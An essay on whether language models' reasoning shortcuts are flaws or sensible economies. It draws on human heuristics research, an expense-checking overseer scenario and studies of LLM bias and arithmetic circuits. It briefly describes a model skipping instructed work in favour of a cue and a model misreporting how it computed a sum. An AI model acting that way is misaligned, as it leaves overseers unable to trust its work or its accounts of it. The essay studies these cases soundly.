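# Heuristic Shortcuts in Language Model Reasoning: Defects or Adaptive Strategies?

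## What a reasoning shortcut is and why its worth is disputed

A heuristic is a rule for reaching an answer without using all the available information or doing all the computation. A traveller who picks the restaurant with the longest queue is using one. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also use heuristics. A shortcut is a heuristic that a language model uses in place of the full computation a task seems to require. For instance, a model asked to check the total of a long column of figures may respond to some feature of the total without adding the figures.

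It isn't clear whether that is a fault. The shortcut may lead to mistakes that nobody notices. It may also give the same answers as the addition with far less computation, and on some problems a crude rule does better than a thorough calculation. Psychologists have argued over the same question about people since the 1970s.

*Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) gives the usual definition of heuristics as efficient mental processes, conscious or not, "that ignore part of the information". For language models, the definition must also cover skipped computation, because a model often has every relevant figure in its input and still doesn't do the arithmetic.

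### How a language model reaches an answer

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers feed the network a huge amount of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the output is wrong. The network picks up patterns this way instead of following rules written by hand, and some of those patterns hold only most of the time.

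The trained model works on tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. In each round, it reads all the text so far, computes the probability of each possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. Each round allows only a limited amount of calculation, so a model that must give its answer in the first tokens can do little calculation beforehand. If it writes down intermediate results first, it can use them in later rounds, much as a person uses scrap paper.

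The text a model writes while working towards an answer is its chain of thought. At first users had to ask for one, with an instruction such as "think step by step". *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) gives the example of 47 × 83, which a model may get wrong if it answers directly but reliably gets right (3,901) if it goes step by step. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward can depend only on whether the answer is correct. When it does, a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning behind it was thorough.

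The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints a riddle with two answers, both adapted from real models' responses. The riddle asks what is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. Without a chain of thought, the model answered "sugar cube" and then explained line by line why that fits, claiming that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. This explanation came after the answer, so it cannot have produced the answer. The reasoning model went through the clues first, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and reached the correct answer, the coffee bean, although one sentence of its reasoning favours the pencil and the candle for a reason that counts against them.

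Reasoning takes time and costs money. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a single problem. The company bills these tokens as output, although customers cannot read them. Developers can choose how much effort a model spends, and the guide recommends one of the highest settings only when their own tests show a clear benefit. It also states that the models automatically use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. If that is right, some economy in reasoning is by design, and a short chain of thought does not prove that something went wrong.

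### Four kinds of shortcut

Shortcuts differ in what the model leaves out. It helps to separate four kinds:

- Deciding by one cue, where a cue is a piece of information used to predict an answer. A model classes a product review as favourable because the word "excellent" occurs in it.
- Recalling a stored pattern. Given a famous riddle with one decisive word changed, a model gives the famous answer.
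- Leaping over steps in an argument. A model checks a formula for the first few whole numbers and concludes that it holds for all of them.
- Stopping early. Asked for every error in a program, a model reports the first one and ends there.

A model can take any of these shortcuts even in an answer that runs for pages, for example by basing its conclusion on a single cue. It can also combine different kinds of shortcut, or switch between them as the wording of a question changes.

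Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, observed a model doing that. They started from the Linda problem, a classic test in which people read about a politically active young woman and judge whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and a feminist. Many choose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When they disguised the problem by changing the woman's name, the model avoided this error in all 100 trials. Then they kept the logic and replaced the story. The model read a short paragraph that reflected somebody's hobby or interest, and judged whether its author more probably had a certain occupation, or had both that occupation and the interest. It made the error in 73% of trials, and in 96% when they put the question in another form.

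Mukherjee and Chang infer that the model had recognised the textbook question and tuned its answer to it. On the unfamiliar versions, it relied on a single cue, resemblance. It changed its answer when reminded that anyone who fits the narrower description also fits the broader one. The model is now old, and current reasoning models may well pass every version. But the experiment is a good warning about test scores, because the model's 100 correct answers out of 100 didn't come from understanding the rule, and only new wording revealed this.

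### Two views of human heuristics

The Linda problem comes from the heuristics and biases research tradition, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman founded in the early 1970s. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) compared judging a probability with judging a distance. People judge sharply outlined objects to be near. This rule is partly right, because the farther things in any given scene look hazier, but it leads people to overestimate distances when visibility is poor and underestimate them when the air is clear. People make similarly systematic errors when they judge probabilities. In one experiment, subjects read brief personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Half were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and half that the group held 30 engineers and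 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the odds on "engineer" should have been 5.44 times as high in the first condition as in the second, but the answers were essentially the same. Subjects judged by how closely a sketch resembled the stereotype of an engineer and ignored the make-up of the group, even when the sketch gave no clue to the man's profession.

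The rival tradition goes back to Herbert Simon, who in 1955 objected to the economists' picture of a decision-maker with complete information and unlimited powers of calculation. No such decision-maker could exist for some problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts Simon's example of chess, where exact calculation would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Simon's alternative was satisficing, which means setting a level that is good enough and taking the first option that reaches it. He offered this form of stopping early as a sensible way to act. He also compared the mind and its surroundings to the two blades of a pair of scissors, since nobody can explain how scissors cut by studying one blade.

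From the 1990s the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues built a research programme on the second blade, the environment in which a rule is used. A rule's environment is the set of problems people use it on and the statistical structure of that set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with birds. Where most insects are on plants and few are flying, a bird that picks them off leaves does better than one that hunts in the air, but neither method is better in general. *Environments That Make Us Smart*, by Todd and Gigerenzer, applies the same idea to tennis. One rule for predicting a match is to pick the player whose name you recognise, if you recognise only one. The collective name recognition of amateurs predicted the winner in 72% of the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, compared with 69% for the experts' ratings. The rule works because people talk about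 players who win. Most people have also heard of Chernobyl, but for reasons unrelated to its size, and few of them rely on recognition when they guess its population.

Rules this simple are also useful outside sport. In *Simple heuristics*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe a procedure that sorts incoming heart-attack patients into high and low risk using at most three yes-or-no questions. One question is whether the patient is older than 62.5 years, and the procedure ignores how much older.

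The two camps are closer than their reputations suggest. Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "quite useful" in general, and Todd and Gigerenzer accept that a heuristic in the wrong environment produces errors. Both agree that heuristics are biased, meaning they lean in a predictable direction. They disagree about whether a bias is in itself a sign of irrationality, because they disagree about the proper standard for judging behaviour. They also dispute the result of the engineer-lawyer experiment. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues repeated it in 1988, they let subjects draw the descriptions blindly from an urn, so that nobody had to take the random selection on trust, and the neglect of the proportions disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky thought the whole dispute was a matter of terminology, but that is hard to maintain once somebody has to act on the answer by retraining a person or a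 machine.

### Why the dispute passes to language models

Language models learn from human writing, which contains both careful proofs and hasty judgments, so their heuristics may have either of two origins. Mukherjee and Chang call the use of heuristics "instrumental" if a model turns to them to match its resources to its objectives, and "mimetic absorption" if it has copied them from human data and applies them whether or not they serve that purpose. They found signs of both. The failures on the reworded Linda problems looked like copying, but in a game of repeated guessing about other players' choices, the models calculated exhaustively as long as they could and switched abruptly to simple rules when the load became too heavy. It is hard to see how a single verdict on model heuristics could cover both cases.

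Gigerenzer's defence of human heuristics also depends on a premise that does not automatically apply to language models. Todd and Gigerenzer expect people to pick fitting heuristics on the whole, because evolution and learning have shaped human minds. A model's shortcuts fit, at best, the texts and tasks it was trained on. The company that deploys the model may have quite different problems, so the fit between rule and environment needs to be checked.

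In another respect, models make the dispute easier to study. An experimenter can vary the length of a model's written reasoning and then read each step, which isn't possible with a human subject's thinking. Bogdan therefore treats models as an unusually clean test of Gigerenzer's claim that less information sometimes gives better judgments. The paper compares the multiplication above with the case of a hospital that has one ventilator and two patients. On the multiplication, longer reasoning helps or does no harm. On the ventilator case, a model identifies the competing moral considerations and reaches a position in three brief steps, whereas over fifteen steps it can drift from one framing to another and end with a less coherent answer. These cases are illustrations, and Bogdan acknowledges that the reasoning a model writes is often not the reasoning that produced its answer, which limits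 the advantage of being able to read it.

### The expense claims and the overseer's question

Suppose a company uses a language model to check its employees' expense claims. Each claim lists meals, taxis and hotel nights, followed by a total. The company instructs the model to add up the items and approve the claim if the total is right. After some weeks, the company's accountant reads the model's chains of thought and finds them suspiciously short. The model hardly ever adds up the items. It seems to rely only on whether the claimed total is a round number, sending back claims with round totals and approving the rest.

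The cue has some basis, because restaurant bills and taxi fares seldom add up to a round sum, and an employee who has lost the receipts and guesses will tend to pick a round number. But someone who adds wrongly will usually get an uneven total, which the model approves. An employee who works out the rule can also evade it by changing the total by a few cents. And if the company starts paying a fixed daily allowance instead of actual costs, honest totals will be round much more often, so the rule will work less well even though the model hasn't changed.

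The accountant stands for an overseer, a person or automated system that judges a model's reasoning or answers. She has to decide whether to treat the shortcut as an error, accept it as a sensible way to save effort, or even prefer it to the full addition.

She cannot settle that from the rule alone. She first needs a standard for judging it, because a rule that departs from the instructions may still cost the company less than thorough checking would. Then she has to establish what the model does. The short chains of thought suggest the round-figure rule, but other rules could produce the same approvals, so she has to test claims on which those rules would give different results. Next she can ask whether the rule works on the sort of claims the company receives. She can also have the model reason for longer and see whether that corrects an answer, leaves it alone, or replaces a right one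 with a wrong one. She can use evidence about which tasks tend to gain from longer reasoning to predict the effect. She also checks whether the model matches its effort to the task, since skimming simple claims and adding up complicated ones would count in its favor. She leaves a closer reading of the written reasoning until late because it is easy to trust too much. After that she can decide whether to accept the shortcut, limit it to certain claims, or correct it.

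## Choosing the standard by which a shortcut is judged

The accountant cannot call the round-figure rule good or bad until she has decided what a good answer is. Psychologists have the same difficulty with human subjects, which the philosopher Aliya Dewey calls the arbitration problem. Researchers can mark the answers to a reasoning task by many different norms, and there seems to be no principled way to choose among them. Some psychologists therefore want to stop marking answers as right or wrong. An overseer still has to judge a model's answers, because she must either let the model carry on or change it.

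### Three standards

The oldest standard is agreement with logic and probability theory. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes this as the classic notion of rationality. On this view, a rational agent reasons by the laws of logic, handles uncertainty by the laws of probability, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for the agent. An overseer can often apply this standard without knowing the right answer. If a model puts the chance of rain at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50%, at least one figure is wrong because they add up to more than 100%. But a model with no information about the weather can still pass this test by always answering 50% to both questions.

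The accuracy standard is the share of right answers a rule gives in the environment where the model uses it, with more harmful errors weighted more heavily. It belongs to ecological rationality, the view that a rule is rational to the degree that it succeeds in its environment. A right answer counts in full even if the reasoning behind it was unsound. On some problems, a simple rule scores higher than an elaborate one. To apply the standard, an overseer needs a sample of real cases whose answers she knows.

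The cost-adjusted standard, based on resource rationality, is accuracy minus the cost of thinking. Lieder and Griffiths value a heuristic at the expected utility of its result minus the expected cost of running it. They define that cost as lost opportunity, since time and effort spent on one decision are not available for the next. The best heuristic is the one with the highest value among those the brain in question can execute. For a language model, the obvious costs are the price of the tokens and the user's wait.

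The same trade-off yields a rule for when to stop:

value of computation = expected improvement in the outcome from one more unit of reasoning − cost of that unit

The model should keep reasoning only as long as the expected improvement in its answer justifies the extra computation. Because this improvement is estimated beforehand, a check that finds no error may still have been worth making. Reasoning that has no chance of changing the answer isn't worth doing, however careful it looks. The rule should also be applied to stretches of reasoning long enough to change the answer. Adding up nine of the ten items on an expense claim usually doesn't show whether the claimed total is right, so a model that applied the rule to each addition separately might never start.

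Satisficing can follow from this rule. Lieder and Griffiths describe a person who is choosing among seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. She takes the second, whose payoffs run from $5.50 to $9.75, without looking at the other five. Economists have shown that no strategy is better than this for certain problems where information is costly. By the same rule, people can also think for too long. In some experiments, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right and try to earn points as fast as they can. Researchers can calculate the best moment to stop gathering evidence, and people stop later than that.

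Lieder and Griffiths offer resource rationality as a method for building models of the mind, and say they did not design it as a new norm for grading human judgments. But its central idea came from computer scientists, who developed it to design programs for machines with limited speed. They called a program bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine. Judging a language model by this standard is close to the idea's original use.

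### One case, three verdicts

Suppose a travel company asks a model for the chance that each flight leaves late and the chance that it leaves on time. The model takes a shortcut, estimating lateness from the weather forecast alone and punctuality from the airline's record alone. For a punctual airline on a stormy day, it estimates a 60% chance of a late departure and a 70% chance of an on-time one.

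This is an error by the logical standard because the figures add up to 130%, and we can tell that without checking any actual flights.

The company, however, uses only the figure for lateness, and rebooks passengers with tight connections when it is above 50%. In a trial of 1,000 flights, the shortcut leads to the right decision 850 times, and longer reasoning that uses all the information does so 870 times. By the accuracy standard, the shortcut is good but slightly worse than the longer reasoning, and the contradiction between the lateness figure and the other figure is harmless because no decision depends on the other figure.

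If a wrong decision costs $8 on average, the 20 extra right decisions are worth $160. If the longer reasoning costs 20 cents a flight, it adds $200 in total. The company should therefore keep the shortcut under the cost-adjusted standard, because doing so leaves it $40 better off.

That verdict could easily change. If a wrong decision costs $50, the longer reasoning is better by $800, although the model behaves exactly as before. And if the company starts selling delay insurance priced on the punctuality figure, it will insure flights cheaply while moving its own passengers off them. Even someone who values only results therefore has a practical reason to care about consistency, because people will eventually use the answers together.

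### Thorstad's defence of the models

Many reports of cognitive bias in language models rest on some version of the logical standard. In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for many of these biases is weaker than it looks. He takes a bias to be a systematic departure from a genuine norm, and counts something as a bias in a model if it would be one in a person. He then borrows the defences that psychologists and philosophers have developed for people. He claims only that anyone who finds those defences convincing for people should find them at least as convincing for models.

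He starts with knowledge effects, in which a reasoner's existing beliefs influence an inference in ways that classical logic doesn't license. His example is the Wason selection task, a card puzzle from the 1960s. Four cards show an ace, a king, a two and a seven, and the subject chooses which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an ace on one side has a two on the other. Only an ace paired with something other than a two could break the rule, so the logical choice is the ace and the seven. Far fewer than 10% of people choose these, and many turn the two instead of the seven. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave versions of the task to the model Chinchilla. It made the logical choice at most about half the time, and no more than 20% of the time in many conditions. It also tended to turn the card corresponding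 to the two.

Thorstad argues in defence that the logical reading of the puzzle is not the only sensible one. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that people read the rule as a claim that two things tend to occur together, and turn the cards they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. If aces and twos are both rare, the two is a good card to turn, because an ace on its back would be unlikely unless the rule held. The seven is less useful, because it will probably have something other than an ace on its back whether or not the rule holds. Chinchilla chose rather well on this reading. It could also learn the logical reading, since its choices moved substantially towards the logical ones after five rounds of practice.

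The argument depends on the assumption of rarity. Vindrola and Crupi (2022), in *Bayesians Too Should Follow Wason*, recalculated the value of turning each card in the usual version of the puzzle, where the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Oaksford and Chater's preferred settings put even numbers on only 27% of cards, and the even card then removes more uncertainty than the odd one, 0.14 against 0.05 on their measure. But nothing in the puzzle suggests that even numbers are scarcer than odd ones. When Vindrola and Crupi set the share at one half and varied the remaining settings in steps of 0.01, the odd card always removed more uncertainty. They allow that rarity may be a fair assumption in everyday life, but say that carrying it over into the puzzle is no more reasonable than falling for an optical illusion.

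In Thorstad's version, an ace and a two are each one of thirteen card values, so it is natural to assume that both are rare. The same choice can be sound with one set of cards and mistaken with another, so a fair assessment of Chinchilla would have to consider each rule separately.

The second example concerns availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily instances come to mind. In 2023, Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng reported such a bias in GPT-3, which they had trained to classify drug interactions described in medical texts. The model chose among five labels, and "no interaction" was correct for 85.2% of the cases in the data. Lin and Ng then replaced every medical term with "N/A". They reasoned that an unbiased model would now choose each label 20% of the time. After training on the full set, the model chose "no interaction" about 72% of the time.

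Thorstad replies that the model had seen thousands of cases, most of them without an interaction, and that by Bayes' rule this experience should guide its guess when the text gives no clue. If anything, 72% is too low. The even split also depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. Merging the four kinds of interaction into one would raise the "unbiased" figure for no interaction from 20% to 50%.

This is the most convincing of his defences. Tversky and Kahneman faulted their subjects for ignoring the proportion of engineers in the group when a sketch gave no clue to the person's profession, and Lin and Ng fault a model for using the same kind of proportion. The defence doesn't cover every result, because after only 100 training examples the model chose "no interaction" nearly 98% of the time, well above that answer's share of the data.

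The last case is anchoring, the pull of an initial figure or suggestion on a later judgment. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, tested two code-writing models, Codex and CodeGen, for it. Each programming problem described what the program should do and gave examples of correct inputs and outputs. They placed a tempting wrong solution before each problem, which might begin with lines from the correct program and then print a value instead of returning it. The models solved fewer problems and tended to include the wrong lines in their own programs.

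Thorstad considers anchoring a bias only when someone gives a suggestion more weight than it deserves. Buyers who will pay more for a house when its asking price is higher are learning from evidence. The planted code was relevant because it resembled the right solution and could contain part of it, and models trained mostly on helpful prompts had no reason to expect a trap. Jones and Steinhardt did not establish how much weight the code deserved. This objection is fair, but it justifies consulting the planted code more than copying it. The models also had the description and the examples, and a program that prints its result instead of returning it fails those examples. Copying the code is clearly a loss by the accuracy standard, but how much the loss matters depends on how often real programmers give a model faulty code.

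Although Thorstad defends some biases in language models, he accepts that framing effects in models are real and undesirable in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a blog post about an earlier version of his paper. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic experiment, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. When the experimenters described the outcomes as lives saved, 28% of people chose the gamble, compared with 78% when they described them as deaths. Jones and Steinhardt gave GPT-3 a range of such choices, and it gambled 45% of the time under the first description and 74% under the second. Thorstad's concession is about a similar result in Talboy and Fuller's *Challenging the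 appearance of machine intelligence* (2023). The current version of his paper instead treats framing as a bias that still needs to be assessed.

The framing effect is hard to excuse because the facts are the same under both descriptions, so nothing in the environment could favour a different choice under each. Even so, Lior and two colleagues (2025) ask in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* whether developers should preserve the effect, so that models stay close to human behaviour, or remove it for the sake of fairness and consistency. A company that uses a model to predict how customers will react to an advertisement has a reason to keep it, but the accountant does not.

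### What the surveys of bias count

Thorstad's three cases contrast with some much larger studies. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 tests for 30 biases and ran them on 20 models. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested eight biases on 45 models. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios, filled in the specifics of each in 25 ways, and presented every version at five levels of detail. This produced 27,500 prompts and, across all models and settings, almost 2.9 million answers.

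The share of answers consistent with a bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for a very small Qwen model. Larger models generally did better, though the gains shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. More detailed prompts reduced most biases but strengthened the tendency to blame a person's character for behaviour that has an outside cause. Training in reasoning helped particularly against framing. The reasoning model QwQ-32B resisted it in 82% of cases, compared with 60% for an ordinary model of the same size.

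These percentages are not error rates, because Knipper and colleagues marked each answer as biased or unbiased independently of whether it was correct. Their illustrations show how much the percentages depend on that marking. In one, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and a surgeon with an 83% success rate. A patient who prefers the second because "success" sounds better has chosen a 17% mortality rate over an 11% one, which is wrong by any of the three standards.

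In another illustration, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, the other dress trousers and a shirt. Guessing that the well-dressed one is the therapist counts as biased, on the grounds that either is equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are evidence of occupation, and a model that used them to guess would be right more often than wrong. An employer may well forbid inferences from appearance for reasons of fairness, but that is not an objection to their accuracy. A third illustration offers a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. Taking the sure coins counts as biased because the gamble is worth 150 on average. Under expected utility theory, though, a person can value the second hundred coins less than the first, so this choice need not violate even the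 logical standard.

The models scored worst on representativeness, the category that includes the therapist example, so some of what the study counts as bias is probably the use of a weak but informative cue. The framing results are harder to explain this way. The best models resisted framing well, with o4-mini doing so in 94% of cases, but many others failed in more than half.

An older study raises a different difficulty for Thorstad. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, defined rationality as following the rules of logic and probability, and gave seven models twelve classic tasks, ten times each. GPT-4, the best model, gave a correct answer with sound reasoning 69.2% of the time. The smallest, a version of Llama 2, was wrong 77.5% of the time. Most of the wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made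 human-like errors most often, in 21.7% of its answers, but another 44% were wrong in other ways. The models also gave inconsistent answers from one run to the next. On one card puzzle, Google's Bard reasoned correctly that two cards needed turning, then named only one in its answer.

The defences Thorstad borrows explain errors that consistently lean in one direction, as they would if the model followed a rule fitted to some environment. They do little to explain why a model gives different answers to the same question. However, all seven models are now obsolete, and the pattern may have arisen because they were weak. *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that as models reason better overall, their remaining errors look increasingly like predictable human fallacies. If that trend holds, the debate about human reasoning is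 more relevant to current models than it was to those of 2024.

### Whether vindication comes too cheaply

Kahneman complained that the defenders of human rationality recognise only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Other critics compared them to Voltaire's Doctor Pangloss, who believed that we live in the best of all possible worlds. The criticism has force because, for almost any mistake, a determined defender can imagine an environment in which the same answer would be right, or suppose that a better answer would have taken more time and effort than it was worth. The procedure that Lieder and Griffiths recommend is open to this abuse. A researcher derives the best heuristic from assumptions about the problem and the mind's limits, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. Enough revisions will produce a match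 with nearly any behaviour. The rarity assumption in the card puzzle shows how such an excuse can be mistaken for a discovery.

Thorstad denies being a follower of Pangloss, and his concession on framing is some evidence for that. But an overseer needs a better safeguard than the defender's good faith, and she can get one by specifying the environment and the costs before she looks at the answers. Psychologists mostly have to guess what environment shaped a human habit and how much effort a minute of thought takes. The accountant has last year's claims on file and knows the price of tokens. If she writes down which claims count and what a wrongful approval costs, nobody can later defend the round-figure rule by describing some other company where it would work.

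A second objection is that nothing adapted models to the tasks they are given, as evolution may have adapted people to theirs. Developers trained models first to predict text and then to earn rewards. One reply comes from *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), which hypothesizes that language captures adaptive judgment, so models acquired human biases, along with the good sense behind them, when they learned language. Even if this is right, that good sense suited people with human memories and human problems, and it may not suit models.

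Rewards used in training can also bias a model. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions and please human raters. The training improved the models, but it also strengthened or introduced biases, including the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior third option changes the choice between the other two.

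The objection also weakens an argument that Thorstad takes from Dasgupta and colleagues. He suggests that if agents as different as people and neural networks give the same odd answer, rational pressure is a likelier cause than a shared mistake. But the networks learned from what people wrote, so they may have copied the answer. A copied rule can still be accurate, but it doesn't deserve the benefit of the doubt that a human habit might, so the overseer has to measure how it performs.

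### When the strategy is not a human one

An overseer can also be too strict. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model which solves a problem differently from people hasn't really solved it. They argue that what matters is whether the strategy is robust and works on new cases. By this standard, a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person uses that method. A model that relies on a giant table of memorised sums can't, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

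They also warn that a model may fail a test because of some demand unrelated to the ability being tested. In one comparison, people outperformed language models at following deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. A tight limit on reasoning tokens can hide an ability in the same way, so the accountant should check that her model had room to write out the sums before she concludes that it cannot add.

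Millière and Rathkopf want to know what a model is capable of, but the accountant wants to know something slightly different. The table of memorised sums would serve her perfectly if it covered every claim she received. The round-figure rule is not a method of addition, human or otherwise, but it might still be good enough for a company whose staff rarely make mistakes. The cost-adjusted standard is the right one for her purpose, as long as she counts the money lost on bad claims as carefully as the money spent on tokens. The logical standard still gives her a cheap additional test. She can submit the same claim twice, with the items in a different order, and if the verdict changes, at least one verdict is wrong.

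## Identifying the shortcut a model uses and the cases where it fails

The accountant suspects that the model sends back claims with round totals, but at least two other rules also fit her files. The model may be sending back claims with large totals, if the round totals she noticed were also large. It may even be adding up the items without writing the sums down. On everyday claims, these rules can give the same results for months.

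### Problems on which the rules disagree

Four invented claims are enough to separate the three rules:

| Items add up to | Claimed total | If the model adds | If it sends back round totals | If it sends back totals over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $214.60 | $214.60 | approve | approve | approve |
| $214.60 | $241.60 | send back | approve | approve |
| $300.00 | $300.00 | approve | send back | approve |
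| $613.20 | $613.20 | approve | approve | send back |

Most real claims resemble the one in the top row, where all three rules give the same verdict, so testing them won't show her which rule the model uses. In each of the other rows, one rule gives a different verdict from the other two. She should try several claims of each kind, because a single verdict from the model may be a fluke.

Tests for shortcuts can easily leave out cases where a cautious rule gives the wrong answer. In February 2026, a riddle spread on social media that asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. But a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk*. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because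 driving is its safe reply to any question of this sort. Asking about someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card can distinguish the two, because that person doesn't need the car there.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions like this. In each pair, a change of a few words, such as a lamp in place of a couch, removes a hidden requirement and reverses the sensible choice. They scored ten models by a simple difference:

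selectivity = how often the model picks the demanding option when the requirement applies − how often it still does so when the requirement is gone

A model that always answers "drive" solves the riddle but scores zero on this measure. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but it also picked the demanding option in 18% of the cases without a requirement, which dropped it from first place to fourth. GPT-5.4 did so in 31% of those cases and human raters in 10%, though the human figure makes them look slightly better than they are because their ratings also decided which questions stayed in the test. An instruction that had raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points on an ordinary set of such questions did not improve its selectivity.

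With seven open models, whose exact output probabilities anyone can read, the team could also vary the cue itself. They moved the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres away. The preference for driving rose with distance, which would have made no difference if the models' choice depended only on needing the car there. The curve was much the same as for a trip to a coffee shop, but shifted towards driving. Six of the seven models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the riddle right, but its curve had the same shape, so its right answer came from the same kind of rule as the others' wrong ones. It preferred walking only weakly even when the coffee shop was ten metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer.

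A model's wrong answers are often more informative than its score. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), which deals mainly with people's errors, argues that success rates reveal differences of degree, while errors reveal differences of kind and so hint at the strategy. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) analyzes the errors of models that are given a record of events and an ordered list of rules, and must apply the first rule whose condition is true. Of the 251 errors made by a model called JEV, 125 came from skipping the right rule for a later one whose condition was also true, 103 from acting on a true fact that had no bearing on the rules, and 23 from falling back on the default action. JEV never applied a rule whose condition was false, but a second model did so in 149 of its 250 errors. The two models made almost the same number of errors but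 would need different repairs.

Sorting the errors suggests explanations, which researchers can test by rewriting the problems. When the researchers put JEV's records into neutral wording, accuracy rose by only half a point, so the wording did not explain the errors. Moving the decisive evidence to the end of the record raised accuracy by at least 7.9 points, and deleting the irrelevant facts raised it by 7.8. Neither change eliminated the ordering errors. The researchers conclude that JEV fails to combine evidence scattered through the record before it applies the rules.

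Tests like these can only eliminate rules that somebody has thought of. If the accountant's model sends back any claim whose total ends in zero, all four of her claims will give misleading results, because every total in the table ends in zero. She would have to notice this and write new claims.

### Altering the model and watching the answer

Researchers with access to a model's internals can test an explanation more directly. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, mainly with Llama3-8B, a small open model. They gave it a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activity with its activity from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If the model's answer moved away from 158 and towards 38, that component contributed to the answer. They repeated this across the network and found a set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's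 performance on problems it could solve.

They then looked at single processing units, or neurons. About 200 in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct answers. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One became active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range slightly more probable. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. The model answers 158 because many of these rules each make that number slightly more probable. The team matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognisable pattern. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that type covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other problems fell by less. They call this arrangement a "bag of heuristics", which is neither the method taught in school nor a memorised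 table of answers.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a tidier arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they described in 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's research series. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92. A parallel path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and concludes that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is correct. Each path on its own throws information away, but the combination is exact as long as the rough estimate is off by less than five. (Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to.)

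The researchers tested the last-digit path by altering it. The component for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model predicted the publication year of a journal article, because the volume number ended in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ended in 9. When they replaced it with the component for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. They could predict the new last digit in advance, which is much better evidence for the path than a plausible diagram.

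The addition example shows overseers that a model that relies on heuristics can still answer correctly, because several crude rules can combine into a correct computation.

Internal methods also have limits, because a model may not use all the information that can be found inside it. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process recorded speech, the speaker's emotion was still readable from parts of the network that contributed nothing directly to the answer. When the researchers replaced the relevant part with its counterpart from a recording with another emotion, the answer seldom moved towards that emotion.

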